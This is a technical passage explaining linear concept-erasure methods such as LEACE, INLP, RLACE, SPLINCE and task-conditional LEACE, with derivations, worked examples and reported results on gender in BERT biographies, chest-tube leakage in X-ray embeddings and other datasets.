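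The last two are equivalent because of how covariance works for a label of this kind. For entry i and class j,

Cov(xᵢ, zⱼ) = P(class j) × (mean of xᵢ in class j − overall mean of xᵢ)

Every class has a positive probability, so the covariance is zero exactly when the class mean equals the overall mean.

Equal class means guarantee guardedness because no linear predictor can then do better than the best constant guess. Suppose we replace each of a linear predictor's outputs with the average output for that example's class. If the loss is convex, this can't increase the average loss, by Jensen's inequality. For example, if two members of a class get scores of 0 and 4, where higher is better, their logistic losses are 0.69 and 0.02, which average 0.36. If both had the average score of 2, the loss would be only 0.13. Since the predictor is linear, its average output for a class is its output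 at the class mean. So if all the class means are equal, the replacement gives every example the same output, and this constant guess does at least as well as the original predictor.

The converse says that if the means differ, some linear predictor beats the constant guess. It is enough to find one loss for which this happens, and logistic loss will do. Suppose there are two classes and a share p of the examples belongs to class 1. The best constant guess gives everyone a probability of p and puts zero weight on the activation. The slope of the average loss with respect to the weights, measured at that point, is

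mean of (p − z)x = p × (overall mean) − p × (mean of class 1) = −p(1 − p)δ

Moving the weights slightly along δ therefore lowers the loss, unless δ is zero. The slope is also minus the covariance between activation and label, so a probe that starts from the constant guess can lower its loss if and only if this covariance is nonzero. *LEACE* extends the argument to any number of classes.

This gives a simple test for an affine eraser r(x) = Px + b. Let Σxz be the matrix of covariances between the entries of x and the labels. Erasure changes this matrix to PΣxz, because adding the constant b does not affect covariance. The eraser therefore achieves linear guardedness if and only if P sends every column of Σxz to zero. With two classes, every column is a multiple of δ, so the condition is Pδ = 0.

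Mean projection passes this test. So does spectral attribute removal (SAL), which orthogonally projects out the directions of Σxz, provided it removes all of them. For a two-valued concept, SAL and mean projection are the same map. Setting P to zero also passes, but it destroys all the information in the activations. The condition only determines what P must delete, so LEACE chooses where P sends the rest in a way that keeps the change small.

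### Whiten, project, unwhiten

LEACE minimises the mean squared distance between x and r(x), subject to PΣxz = 0. Its solution uses a change of coordinates called whitening. Let μ be the overall mean and Σ the covariance matrix of the activations. Multiplying x − μ by W = Σ^(−1/2) gives coordinates that each have variance 1 and are uncorrelated with one another. The formula is

r(x) = x − W⁻¹QW(x − μ)

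where Q is the orthogonal projection onto the columns of WΣxz. It works in three steps:

1. Subtract the mean and whiten, which gives y = W(x − μ).
2. Project y onto the subspace that covaries with the labels, which gives Qy.
3. Undo the whitening and subtract the result, W⁻¹Qy, from x.

If the activations do not vary in some direction, Σ has no inverse. LEACE then uses a pseudoinverse, which inverts Σ only in the directions where the activations vary.

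To see why this is the best choice, rotate the whitened coordinates so that only the first ℓ of them covary with the labels. Each entry of the original activation is a weighted sum of them:

xᵢ − μᵢ = a₁y₁ + a₂y₂ + … + a_d y_d

The erased entry is another weighted sum, with weights a′. It has zero covariance with the labels only if its first ℓ weights are zero. Because the whitened coordinates are uncorrelated and have variance 1, the mean squared change in the entry is (a′₁ − a₁)² + … + (a′_d − a_d)². The first ℓ terms are unavoidable, and the formula makes the rest zero by leaving the other weights unchanged.

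The argument treats each entry separately, so the answer does not depend on how the entries are weighted. *LEACE* proves that the same map minimises the mean squared change under every inner product, meaning every way of stretching or rotating the space before measuring distance. This matters because we usually don't know which directions a network depends on most.

For two classes the formula becomes shorter. With w = Σ⁻¹δ,

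r(x) = x − [w · (x − μ) / (w · δ)] δ

LEACE measures how far a point lies along w but moves the point along δ. Unless w and δ are parallel, the projection is oblique, meaning that it does not move points at right angles to the subspace where they end up. LEACE differs from deleting the concept direction only in its use of whitening. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that if the activations have mean zero and Σ is the identity matrix, then w = δ and the two methods are the same.

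An oblique projection can change the data less than an orthogonal one, even though an orthogonal projection moves every point to the nearest place in its target subspace, because the theorem does not dictate that subspace and an oblique projection can use a better one. *LEACE* gives a small example in which the first entry x₁ and the label z are independent, each equal to −1 or 1 with equal probability, and the second entry is x₂ = x₁ + z. Only x₂ is correlated with the label, so the best orthogonal eraser sets it to zero, at a mean squared change of 2. But x₁ is independent of the label and still predicts part of x₂, so an oblique eraser can replace x₂ with x₁. This removes only the z in the sum, for a mean squared change of 1. In effect, LEACE uses the remaining information to rebuild what it can of the deleted component.

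### One example by all three methods

Take two equally large classes with normally distributed activations and means of (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so that δ = (2, 2) and the overall mean is zero. Within each class, the first entry has variance 1, the second has variance 9, and the two are uncorrelated. In the combined data, the gap between the means adds 1 to both variances and creates a covariance of 1. The variances are therefore 2 and 10, and for any fixed numbers a₁ and a₂

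mean of (a₁x₁ + a₂x₂)² = 2a₁² + 2a₁a₂ + 10a₂²

This is all we need to compute the changes.

Before erasure, the best linear probe weights each entry by its gap divided by its variance within the classes, which gives weights of (2, 2/9), a ratio of 9 to 1. Along that direction the means are √(4/1 + 4/9) = 2.11 standard deviations apart, so a cut-off halfway between them classifies Φ(2.11/2) = 85.4% of cases correctly, where Φ(t) is the share of a standard normal distribution below t.

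The first round of INLP deletes the probe's direction, (9, 1)/√82. The mean squared change is (2 × 81 + 2 × 9 + 10)/82 = 190/82 = 2.3. Only the perpendicular direction, (1, −9)/√82, remains. Along it, the gap between the means is 16/√82 = 1.77, and the variance within each class is (1 + 81 × 9)/82 = 8.90, for a standard deviation of 2.98. The classes are still 1.77/2.98 = 0.59 standard deviations apart, so a new probe reaches Φ(0.30) = 61.6% accuracy. A second round deletes this direction too, which sets every activation to zero. The total mean squared change is then the sum of the two variances, 12.

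**Mean projection** deletes the direction (1, 1)/√2, which produces a mean squared change of (2 + 2 + 10)/2 = 7.0. The only information left is x₁ − x₂, which has a mean of zero and the same distribution in both classes, so no probe can do better than 50%. RLACE also uses orthogonal projections and would ideally find the same solution, because no other single orthogonal deletion equalises the means.

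**LEACE.** Inverting the covariance matrix gives Σ⁻¹δ = (18/19, 2/19), again in the proportion 9 to 1. With w = (9, 1) we have w · δ = 20, and the formula gives

r(x) = x − [(9x₁ + x₂)/20] (2, 2) = x − (0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂)(1, 1)

The erased activation works out to (x₁ − x₂) times (0.1, −0.9). It depends only on x₁ − x₂, so accuracy is again 50%. Erasure changes both entries by the same amount, so the mean squared change is 2 × (2 × 0.81 + 2 × 0.09 + 10 × 0.01) = 2 × 1.9 = 3.8.

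| Eraser | Best linear accuracy afterwards | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.4% | 0 |
| INLP, one round | 61.6% | 2.3 |
| INLP, two rounds | 50% | 12 |
| Mean projection | 50% | 7.0 |
| LEACE | 50% | 3.8 |

LEACE moves every point to the line 9x₁ + x₂ = 0, which is also the line that INLP's first round projects onto. INLP takes the shortest route to that line, a change of 2.3, but leaves the class means apart. LEACE moves points along δ, which makes the class means coincide but adds 1.5 to the change. Mean projection also moves points along δ, but stops at the line x₁ + x₂ = 0. This requires a large change to the second entry, which varies mostly for reasons unrelated to the concept.

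LEACE's advantage holds on average, but it can do worse on individual points. It sends (1, −5) to (0.6, −5.4), which is slightly longer than the original, whereas an orthogonal projection never lengthens a vector. *LEACE* reports that such growth caused trouble when the method was applied at every layer of a network. The remedy was to mix LEACE with the orthogonal projection when necessary. Any mixture of the two still sends δ to zero, so the guarantee still holds.

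An even smaller change is possible for someone who knows the label of every activation at the time of erasure. *LEACE* derives this version, called Oracle LEACE:

x′ = x − ΣxzΣzz⁻¹(z − mean of z)

Here Σzz is the covariance matrix of the labels, inverted with a pseudoinverse if necessary. The formula subtracts from x what a linear regression on the label predicts, but keeps the overall mean. In the example, it shifts one class by (−1, −1) and the other by (1, 1), a mean squared change of 2. Differences between points in the same class stay the same. The drawback is that this method needs the label for every new input, which ordinary LEACE does not.

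### INLP, RLACE and LEACE on the biographies

Ravfogel and colleagues compared RLACE with INLP on BERT's final-layer activations for the biographies. They compressed the activations to 300 dimensions, then erased gender and retrained the layer that predicts professions. The majority-class rate for gender was 53.5%. The gender gap in the last column is the root-mean-square measure of bias used in the earlier INLP experiment.

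| Eraser | Directions removed | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 99.3% | 79.1% | 0.145 |
| INLP | 1 | 99.0% | 79.1% | 0.137 |
| INLP | 100 | 53.2% | 71.9% | 0.099 |
| RLACE | 1 | 52.5% | 78.9% | 0.109 |
| RLACE | 100 | 52.8% | 77.3% | 0.102 |

One RLACE direction did what INLP needed about 100 directions to do, and it reduced profession accuracy by 0.3 points instead of 7.2. RLACE with 100 directions removed a third of the dimensions, just as INLP did, but lost only 1.9 points, so the number of lost dimensions does not explain most of INLP's loss in this experiment. A plausible explanation is that each INLP round deletes a direction that still predicts gender, and many such directions also help to predict professions. Once RLACE has removed the gap between the means, its other 99 directions have no such reason to be useful for predicting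 professions.

INLP did much less harm in a BERT model already trained to predict professions. The model's profession accuracy fell only from 85.1% to 85.0% after 100 rounds of INLP, and stayed at 85.1% after RLACE removed one direction. But the gender gap also shrank only slightly, from 0.123 to 0.113 with INLP and to 0.117 with RLACE.

*LEACE* repeated the test on BERT's final layer with all three methods, running INLP and RLACE at eight settings from 1 to 100 directions. The paper plotted the gender accuracy of a new linear probe against the mean squared change. Only LEACE reached the majority-class rate with a small change, and it deleted only one direction. RLACE came close, but INLP did not. LEACE was about a hundred times faster than RLACE because it uses a formula instead of gradient steps.

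Applying LEACE without retraining the profession classifier lowered its accuracy from 79.3% to 77.3% and the gender gap from 0.198 to 0.084. Retraining the classifier on the erased activations raised accuracy to 78.1% but also raised the gap to 0.158, so most of the improvement in fairness depended on keeping the original classifier. A gap can remain even when gender is linearly guarded, because guardedness equalises the mean activations of men and women over all biographies, while the gap compares men and women within each profession.

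### When the smaller change matters

LEACE's advantage over mean projection depends on how the activations are used afterwards. In *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) prove that for some uses it has no advantage. If two projections have the same kernel, new linear classifiers trained separately on their outputs without regularisation (a penalty on large weights) make identical predictions, assuming the loss has a unique minimum.

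The proof uses the fact that the two outputs contain the same information. Let A and B be the projections, which have the same kernel. If Ax = Ax′, then A(x − x′) = 0, so x − x′ lies in the kernel and Bx = Bx′. Each output of A therefore corresponds to exactly one output of B, and the correspondence is linear and reversible. Any weights applied to A's output can be converted into weights that give the same scores on B's output. The loss depends only on the scores, so the best achievable scores are the same.

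In the two-dimensional example, mean projection outputs (x₁ − x₂) times (0.5, −0.5), and LEACE outputs (x₁ − x₂) times (0.1, −0.9). A new classifier can extract x₁ − x₂ from either output and rescale it, so the difference in mean squared change (7.0 for mean projection, 3.8 for LEACE) does not affect the classifier.

Regularisation breaks this equivalence because the same score may need larger weights on one output than on the other. To produce the score x₁ − x₂, the shortest possible weight vector has length 1.41 after mean projection but 1.10 after LEACE. A penalty on large weights therefore restrains the classifier trained after mean projection more. When Holstege and colleagues compared LEACE and SAL with a third projection that has the same kernel, the differences in accuracy became indistinguishable from zero as they lowered the penalty.

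The distortion matters most when nothing downstream is retrained. Suppose a fixed network uses the first entry, x₁, which has a variance of 2. Mean projection replaces x₁ with (x₁ − x₂)/2, and the mean squared error is 3.5 because this mixes in noise from x₂, which varies much more. Replacing x₁ with its mean would give an error of 2. LEACE's error is 1.9. It can never exceed the variance of x₁, because replacing x₁ with its mean is always an allowed solution and LEACE finds the one with the smallest error.

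Holstege and colleagues measured both situations on the full set of biographies, erasing gender from the last layer of a BERT model. The table gives accuracy at predicting the profession.

| Eraser | Last layer fixed | Last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.31% | 81.55% |
| SAL | 78.35% | 81.47% |
| LEACE | 81.07% | 81.62% |

SAL is the same as mean projection here because gender has two values in the data. With the last layer fixed, SAL lowered the score by 3.0 points and LEACE lowered it by 0.2, with standard errors below 0.2. After retraining, the three results were within 0.2 points of each other, with standard errors above 1. They were this close even though the retraining included a penalty on large weights, which the theorem does not cover.

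The choice between the two erasers therefore matters mostly for interventions inside a working language model, where retraining all the later layers is usually impractical and would defeat the purpose of an experiment on the existing network. Someone who only wants to train a new linear classifier on the erased activations could use either. INLP is different, because its kernel contains many more directions and no retraining can recover the information they carried.

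### How much survives on new data

The theorem is about the true class means, but an eraser is computed from estimates of them, so the guarantee holds exactly only on the sample used to fit the eraser. On new data, the error can be large if there are many dimensions and few examples.

Suppose activations have 4,096 dimensions, a common width for language models, with independent noise of variance 1 in each dimension. Suppose also that the true difference δ between the class means has length 20, and that the experimenter has 128 examples per class. In each dimension, the estimated difference has an error with variance 1/128 + 1/128 = 1/64. Over all 4,096 dimensions, the squared length of the error is about 4,096/64 = 64, so the error has length about 8.

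In so many dimensions, a random error is almost perpendicular to the true difference δ. The estimated difference therefore has length √(20² + 8²) ≈ 21.5, and the sine of the angle between it and δ is 8/21.5 ≈ 0.37. Projecting out the estimate leaves 37% of δ's length, or 7.4.

The class can still be recovered from that residue. The classes remain 7.4 standard deviations apart, and the best linear classifier gets more than 99.9% of new cases right. Even a probe that uses only the difference between the class means, estimated from 128 fresh examples per class, would reach about 99% accuracy.

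Switching to LEACE would not help with this. Its kernel is spanned by the same estimated difference, so a new unregularised linear classifier could recover as much as after mean projection.

A stronger concept leaves only a slightly larger residue. Doubling the length of δ from 20 to 40 would increase the surviving difference from 7.4 to 7.8. He and colleagues find the same pattern for LEACE in whitened coordinates. When the concept is strong relative to the estimation error, the squared length of the residue grows in proportion to d/n, the number of dimensions divided by the number of examples, and no longer depends on the concept's strength.

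More data therefore helps only slowly, because halving the residue takes four times as many examples. With 12,800 examples per class, the remaining difference in the example would be 0.8, and the best linear classifier would still reach 66% accuracy. Lowering that accuracy to 51% would take about 3.3 million examples per class.

Researchers often have more examples per dimension than in the first case. The biographies have about 256,000 training examples, and BERT has 768 dimensions. Assuming equal classes, the same calculation gives a residue of 0.11 standard deviations and a best accuracy of about 52%, which is consistent with LEACE reducing a probe's accuracy to the majority-class rate there. Erasers fitted on a few hundred prompts in a large language model are much closer to the first case, and testing them on the sample used to fit them would not reveal the residue.

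### When erasing a concept erases everything

LEACE deletes as many dimensions as the rank of Σxz, which is its number of independent columns. For a concept with k classes this is at most k − 1, as with mean projection. The formula also works for concepts made up of one or more continuous numbers, although the guarantee then covers only linear regression with squared error. If such a concept has as many numbers as the activation has dimensions, Σxz can have full rank. Its columns then span the whole space, and the only matrix that sends them all to zero is P = 0, so LEACE replaces every activation with the overall mean.

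Tello Ayala, Perlis and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views*, encountered this problem while studying medical predictions. They wanted to know what a model learns from a patient's full record beyond the data experts select, such as psychiatric codes. One approach is to treat the expert data's entire embedding (the list of numbers a network computes for it) as the concept and erase it from the full record's embedding.

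They illustrate the result with four independent factors. The expert data contain the first factor exactly, a noisy version of the second with a correlation of 0.7, and poor versions of the other two with correlations of 0.3. Each poor version accounts for only 9% of its factor's variance, but its covariance with the factor is not zero, so Σxz has rank four and LEACE deletes all four factors. A linear regression on the erased embedding recovers none of the variance in any factor.

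LEACE cannot remove only 9% of a factor. Its input is only the full record, in which the factor is a single number, and any nonzero multiple of that number would still covary with the expert version. Oracle LEACE avoids the collapse because it uses each patient's expert data, subtracting the part of the record that a regression on that data predicts. This leaves 91% of the variance of the two weakly shared factors recoverable, but it also leaves 51% of the variance of the strongly shared factor, which was meant to be removed.

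Tello Ayala and colleagues instead whiten both embeddings and remove only the directions whose correlation with the expert data reaches a chosen threshold. A threshold between 0.3 and 0.7 deletes the first two factors and leaves the last two intact. The result is not linearly guarded, because the two remaining factors still predict their expert versions to some extent.

Sampling error makes a collapse more likely. A covariance estimated from a finite sample is almost never exactly zero, even between unrelated quantities. If a concept is represented by as many numbers as the activation has dimensions, the estimated covariance can therefore have full rank even when the true covariance involves only a few directions. An exact LEACE fit to that estimate deletes everything.

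## Removing a concept that is correlated with the task

Erasure is hardest when the concept is correlated with the task the activations are used for. If most nurses in a data set are women, information about profession also predicts gender, so erasing gender may delete information about profession. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that INLP can damage task information even when its probe doesn't need that information. LEACE avoids damage caused by the probe because it doesn't train one, but it can still delete task information that is correlated with the concept.

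### Why a gender probe uses profession

The proof assumes conditions that favour the probe. Some entries of the activation depend only on the concept, the rest depend only on the task, and a straight boundary can separate the concept's two values using the concept entries alone. A clean probe, meaning one that gives the task entries zero weight, would be 100% accurate.

Many probes can reach 100% accuracy, however, and the training method determines which one results. A support vector machine finds the maximum-margin probe, the one whose boundary is farthest from the nearest examples. Logistic regression approaches the same probe on separable data if trained long enough.

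Kumar and colleagues illustrate the problem with two-dimensional activations, in which one entry is for profession and the other for gender. Six people are enough to work it through. Let the first entry be 1 for nurses and −1 for surgeons, and let the second be positive for women and negative for men:

- The women are two nurses, at (1, 1) and (1, 3), and a surgeon at (−1, 3).
- The men are two surgeons, at (−1, −1) and (−1, −3), and a nurse at (1, −3).

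The clean probe uses the direction (0, 1). Its nearest examples are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so its margin is 1. If the probe is tilted to (1, 1)/√2, the nurse at (1, 1) and the surgeon at (−1, 3) both score 2/√2 = 1.41, and the nurse at (1, 3) scores 2.83. The men's scores are the negatives of these. The margin is now 1.41, the largest possible for these examples, so the maximum-margin probe weights profession as heavily as gender.

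The tilt helps because the two nearest examples, a female nurse and a male surgeon, both follow the correlation. In general, the lemma requires only that the task entries separate the clean probe's nearest examples by concept. To prove it, scale the clean probe's weights w so that the nearest examples score exactly 1, and let e be a direction of length one in the task entries that separates those examples. Then consider the probe

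α (w · concept entries) + ‖w‖ √(1 − α²) (e · task entries)

The tilted probe's weights have the same length for every α, so higher scores mean a larger margin. At α = 0.99, the first term loses 1% of its value, while the factor √(1 − α²) in the second term is already 0.14. When α is close enough to 1, the second term adds more to the scores of the nearest examples than the first term loses. The other examples already scored more than 1, and they stay above 1 if the tilt is small enough. Some tilted probe therefore has a larger margin than the clean one. A few examples near the boundary can cause this, whatever the correlation in the rest of the data.

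### What the projections do to the task

INLP now deletes the direction (1, 1)/√2, which turns an activation (p, g) into (p − g)/2 times (1, −1). Suppose a profession classifier reads only the first entry and labels a person a nurse if it is positive and a surgeon if it is negative. Before the projection, it classified all six people correctly, regardless of gender. Afterwards, the female nurse at (1, 3) has a first entry of −1 and is labeled a surgeon, while the male nurse at (1, −3) has a first entry of 2. Two of the six people are mapped to zero. The classifier separates the other four by gender, labeling both women surgeons and both men nurses.

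The first part of Kumar and colleagues' theorem generalises this. If the probe gives weight to both kinds of entry, the projection mixes them, and later projections cannot separate them. In the example, only p − g remains, and it is −2 for both (1, 3) and (−1, 1). If the probe uses only task entries, the first projection damages the task and leaves the concept unchanged.

The second part concerns further rounds. Deleting a direction w of length one changes the squared length of an activation z to

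‖z′‖² = ‖z‖² − (w · z)²

The length therefore falls in every round where w is new and z has a component along it, and enough rounds reduce the activation to zero. INLP could largely avoid this by stopping early enough, but the correlation makes that unlikely. Suppose INLP has removed every concept entry, and profession and gender labels agree for 80% of people. A new probe can still predict gender from profession alone with 80% accuracy. If INLP runs until the probe does no better than chance, it must also delete the profession information.

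Kumar and colleagues saw a similar floor in adversarial removal, which trains extra layers to make a probe fail. The probe's accuracy stopped falling at about the level the correlation implied, well above 50%.

### INLP on classifiers that do not use the concept

To measure the damage, Kumar and colleagues needed classifiers that they knew did not use the concept. They trained each classifier only on examples with one value of the concept, such as tweets by people of one gender, so that the concept could not help it. They then froze each classifier and ran INLP on its activations. Removing only the concept should not change these classifiers' outputs.

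They varied the correlation κ from 0.5 (no correlation) upwards, where κ is the share of examples on which the task and concept labels agree. They used RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, for the three real data sets and summed GloVe word vectors for the synthetic one.

| Data set | Task | Concept removed | Task accuracy after INLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic text | Does the sentence contain a number word? | Sentence length | 50% at every κ |
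| MultiNLI | Does one sentence contradict another? | Negation words | Random guessing at every κ above 0.5 |
| Twitter-PAN16 | Does the tweet mention another user? | Author's gender | Below 60% at every κ above 0.5 |
| Twitter-AAE | Is the sentiment positive or negative? | Author's race | Below 60% at every κ above 0.5 |

On the real data, the runs with κ = 0.5 serve as a control. INLP deleted directions in those runs too but did less harm, so losing dimensions cannot by itself explain the collapse at higher correlations. The synthetic data give weaker evidence for this because accuracy reached 50% even without any correlation, although it fell faster when κ was higher.

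INLP's inventors suggest stopping as soon as task accuracy starts to fall. Kumar and colleagues tested this on the synthetic text by changing a sentence's length and measuring how much the predicted probability of a number word moved. With κ = 0.8, accuracy first dropped at the seventh projection. By then, changing the length moved the prediction by about 25%, more than it had before INLP began. Stopping at that point would have left a classifier that depended more on the concept than the original did. The same thing happened in the example of the six people, where the first projection made a fair classifier sort by gender.

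Nobody can rewrite a tweet so that only its author's gender changes, so for real data they proposed a spuriousness score. It looks at the minority groups, the examples that go against the correlation, and compares a classifier's accuracy there with that of a clean classifier:

spuriousness = |1 − (accuracy on minority groups) / (clean accuracy on minority groups)|

If a clean classifier gets 80% of these examples right and a second classifier gets 60%, the second classifier's score is 0.25. On the synthetic text, the score correlated with the direct measurement at 0.83.

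These results also undermine the reasoning behind amnesic probing, which concludes that a network used a concept if its accuracy drops after INLP.

### What closed-form erasure still removes

Kumar and colleagues conjecture that every method based on a probing classifier will fail in similar ways. The conjecture does not cover LEACE and mean projection, because they use class means instead of a probing classifier. Every example contributes to a class mean, not only those near a decision boundary.

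For the six people, the average activation is (1/3, 7/3) for women and (−1/3, −7/3) for men. The difference δ therefore points along (1, 7), which is much closer to pure gender than the probe's direction, (1, 1). Deleting δ leaves only the value of 7p − g. This is positive for all three nurses and negative for all three surgeons, so a profession classifier can still label all six people correctly.

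The direction (1, 7) nevertheless contains some profession, because two thirds of the women are nurses and only one third of the men are. He and colleagues separate the two sources. Let the concept label and the task label each be 0 or 1. Among examples with task label w, let c_w be the covariance between activation and concept, μ_w the mean activation, and ρ_w the share that has the concept. Let q be the share of all examples with task label 1. Then

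Σxz = (1 − q) c₀ + q c₁ + q(1 − q)(ρ₁ − ρ₀)(μ₁ − μ₀)

The first two terms come from differences between women and men within a profession. The last term points along the difference between the professions and grows with the correlation. In the example, the first two terms add up to (0, 1.11) and the last term is (0.17, 0.06). LEACE must bring the whole sum to zero, so it removes part of the task signal even with a perfect estimate of the covariance.

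### SPLINCE: keeping the covariance with the task

Holstege and colleagues add a second requirement to address this loss. Their method, SPLINCE, guards the concept while keeping the activation's covariance with the task label exactly as it was. Write τ for that covariance. The projection P must then satisfy

Pδ = 0 and Pτ = τ

For a two-valued concept and task, every suitable projection that changes the activations as little as possible has the form P = I − δvᵀ. The vector v must satisfy v · δ = 1, so that P maps δ to zero, and v · τ = 0, so that P leaves τ unchanged. SPLINCE uses the v that meets both conditions with the smallest mean squared change to the activations. LEACE solves the same problem without the condition on τ. No solution exists if δ and τ are parallel, because P would have to remove and preserve the same direction.

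In the example, τ points along (3, 1). LEACE outputs (7p − g)/38 times (5, −3), and SPLINCE outputs (7p − g)/20 times (3, 1). SPLINCE preserves the covariance but raises the mean squared change from 6.1 to 7.0. The table shows the value that a fixed profession classifier would read from the first entry for each of the three nurses.

| Eraser | Woman at (1, 1) | Woman at (1, 3) | Man at (1, −3) | Average |
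|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| INLP, one round | 0 | −1 | 2 | 0.33 |
| LEACE | 0.79 | 0.53 | 1.32 | 0.88 |
| SPLINCE | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.50 | 1 |

SPLINCE restores the nurses' average but widens the gap between the female nurses and the male one. Both effects occur because SPLINCE keeps the same number as LEACE, 7p − g, and only rescales it and places it along a different direction.

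Holstege and colleagues report that SPLINCE did better than other erasers on the biographies and on Winobias, a test of gender stereotypes in how models interpret pronouns. Their theorem about projections with the same kernel implies that the advantage over LEACE disappears after retraining a linear classifier without penalizing large weights. Later comparisons are consistent with this. On chest X-rays, He and colleagues found that SPLINCE and LEACE differed by at most 0.009 in AUROC for retrained linear classifiers.

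Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, compared several erasers by worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy across the combinations of task label and concept label. They included only runs after which a linear probe scored below 10% on an adjusted scale of leakage. Waterbirds, the first data set in the table, contains pictures of land birds and waterbirds, and the concept to be erased is the background.

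| Eraser | Waterbirds | Biographies | Tweet mentions | Jigsaw comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.54% | 78.77% | 39.20% | 53.29% |
| INLP | 27.88% | 59.47% | 52.05% | 55.64% |
| LEACE | 13.71% | 59.47% | 50.45% | 52.59% |
| SPLINCE | 13.71% | 58.98% | 50.45% | 52.59% |
| Disentangling, then LEACE | 74.45% | 81.61% | 58.04% | 60.58% |

Erasure raised worst-group accuracy on the tweets, barely changed it on the comments, and severely reduced it on the other two datasets. On Waterbirds, LEACE brought it far below the 50% expected from random guessing. INLP did better there, perhaps partly because it removed less of the concept, leaving 6.88% leakage. Several methods recovered much of their accuracy when Pont and Garth allowed more leakage.

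The last row shows their own remedy. Before any erasure, they train a transformation of the activations to reduce interference, defined as the share of the task signal that disappears when LEACE removes the concept. For example, if a probe's improvement over a constant guess falls from 0.4 to 0.1 after erasure, interference is 0.75. Averaged over seven erasers and all four data sets, this step raised worst-group accuracy by 21.89 points. The gain must come from transformations that are nonlinear or discard information, because after an invertible linear transformation LEACE would delete the same information in the new coordinates.

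### Leakage within each task class

In the table of nurses, the surviving number 7p − g is 6 and 4 for the two women and 10 for the man, so anyone who knows that these three people are nurses can tell their gender with a cut-off at 8. Gender is still linearly guarded, because 7p − g averages zero for both women and men. He and colleagues use the term conditional leakage for information about the concept that the activations add to what the task label already reveals.

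They prove that conditional leakage is unavoidable after global erasure. Their main case is a hospital's collection of 19,237 chest X-rays, where the task is to detect a collapsed lung and the concept is a chest tube. About 88% of patients with a tube have a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the others. Take any linear score of the erased activations, and suppose that it has no conditional leakage on average, so its mean is g₁ for patients with a collapsed lung and g₀ for the rest, tube or no tube. The means for patients with and without a tube are then

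g₀ + 0.88 (g₁ − g₀) and g₀ + 0.11 (g₁ − g₀)

They differ by 0.77 (g₁ − g₀). Linear guardedness requires this difference to be zero, so g₁ = g₀, and the average score does not depend on the lung. If the task and the concept are correlated, a linearly guarded activation must either lose its linear task signal or leak the concept within at least one task class. SPLINCE keeps the task signal by design, so in that case it always leaks the concept within at least one class.

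Even an activation that is fully statistically independent of the concept can reveal it to anyone who knows the task label. For example, if the task label and the concept are independent fair coin flips and the activation records only whether they match, the activation is independent of the concept, but the activation and the task label together determine it.

The proof also shows that better probes would not be enough to pass Kumar and colleagues' test. When the task and concept are correlated, a clean, informative linear classifier has the kind of score that global guardedness rules out, so any eraser that achieves guardedness must change that classifier's output, whether or not the eraser uses a probe.

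On the X-rays, the forced change lowered the scores of patients with tubes. This did the most harm when comparing a patient who had a collapsed lung and a tube with a patient who had neither, the most common kind of comparison across the two tube groups. If scores are normally distributed and the mean scores for the two diagnoses are Δ standard deviations apart within each tube group, the AUROC for such pairs falls from Φ(Δ/√2) to Φ((1 − β)Δ/√2). With the β of 0.77 from above, an AUROC of 0.886 would become 0.61. He and colleagues measured a fall from 0.949 to 0.614, and about three quarters of LEACE's total loss came from pairs of patients who differed in tube status.

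Common audits miss conditional leakage. After LEACE, an attacker who knew the diagnosis could still use the activations to predict the tube among patients with the same diagnosis, with an AUROC of 0.771 (chance is 0.5). One common audit misses this because it only checks whether the activations predict the tube better than the diagnosis does. The activations alone reached an AUROC of 0.804, compared with 0.886 for the diagnosis alone, so the release seemed to reveal nothing extra.

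### Erasing within each task class

He and colleagues' remedy is task-conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE), which removes only c₀ and c₁, the covariances within each task class, and leaves the correlation between task and concept intact. It applies the ordinary LEACE formula to two new labels. The first equals the concept label minus its class average for patients with a collapsed lung, and zero for everyone else. The second is defined the same way for patients without a collapsed lung. The result is a single affine map that deletes at most two directions. Fitting the map requires task and concept labels, but applying it to a new activation does not.

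For the six people, both within-profession covariances point along (0, 1), and TC-LEACE outputs (p, p/3). It leaves the first entry unchanged, so the fair profession classifier works as before. The second entry becomes the average gender value for the person's profession. Female and male nurses therefore have identical activations, and gender can be guessed only from profession.

The next table gives AUROCs for the X-rays, with activations from RAD-DINO, a model trained on chest X-rays.

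| Prediction | No erasure | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear probe | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Tube, diagnosis unknown | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, within a diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Tube, within a diagnosis, linear attacker | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |

TC-LEACE avoided about three quarters of the linear probe's loss, with almost the same leakage within a diagnosis. It would have scored worse in an audit that ignored the diagnosis (0.857 against 0.804), because such an audit also counts what the diagnosis itself reveals about the concept. Neither eraser gave much protection against nonlinear attackers.

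Sampling error probably explains why the linear attacker's score of 0.624 is above chance even though TC-LEACE removes linear leakage within each diagnosis. Few patients have a tube without a collapsed lung, so the eraser estimated one of its directions in 768 dimensions from about 100 cases. When He and colleagues fitted the erasers on the released activations themselves, a linear attacker scored 0.502 and 0.483 within the two diagnoses after TC-LEACE, compared with 0.564 and 0.530 after LEACE.

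Subtracting the concept's average effect from each activation, as Oracle LEACE does, can make conditional leakage worse. He and colleagues tested a method of this kind that others had proposed for medical images. The method raised a neural network's AUROC for the tube within a diagnosis by 0.066 to 0.142 compared with no erasure. In the example of the six people, the first entry was 1 for all nurses. Subtracting the women's average of 1/3 and the men's average of −1/3 changes it to 0.67 for the female nurses and 1.33 for the male nurse, so the entry now reveals their gender.

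The choice between global and conditional erasure depends on the purpose. A lender who wants average scores to be equal for men and women needs global erasure, and has to accept some loss of accuracy if the groups differ on the outcome. A hospital that shares activations for one diagnosis needs conditional erasure, because its concern is what the activations reveal beyond that diagnosis.

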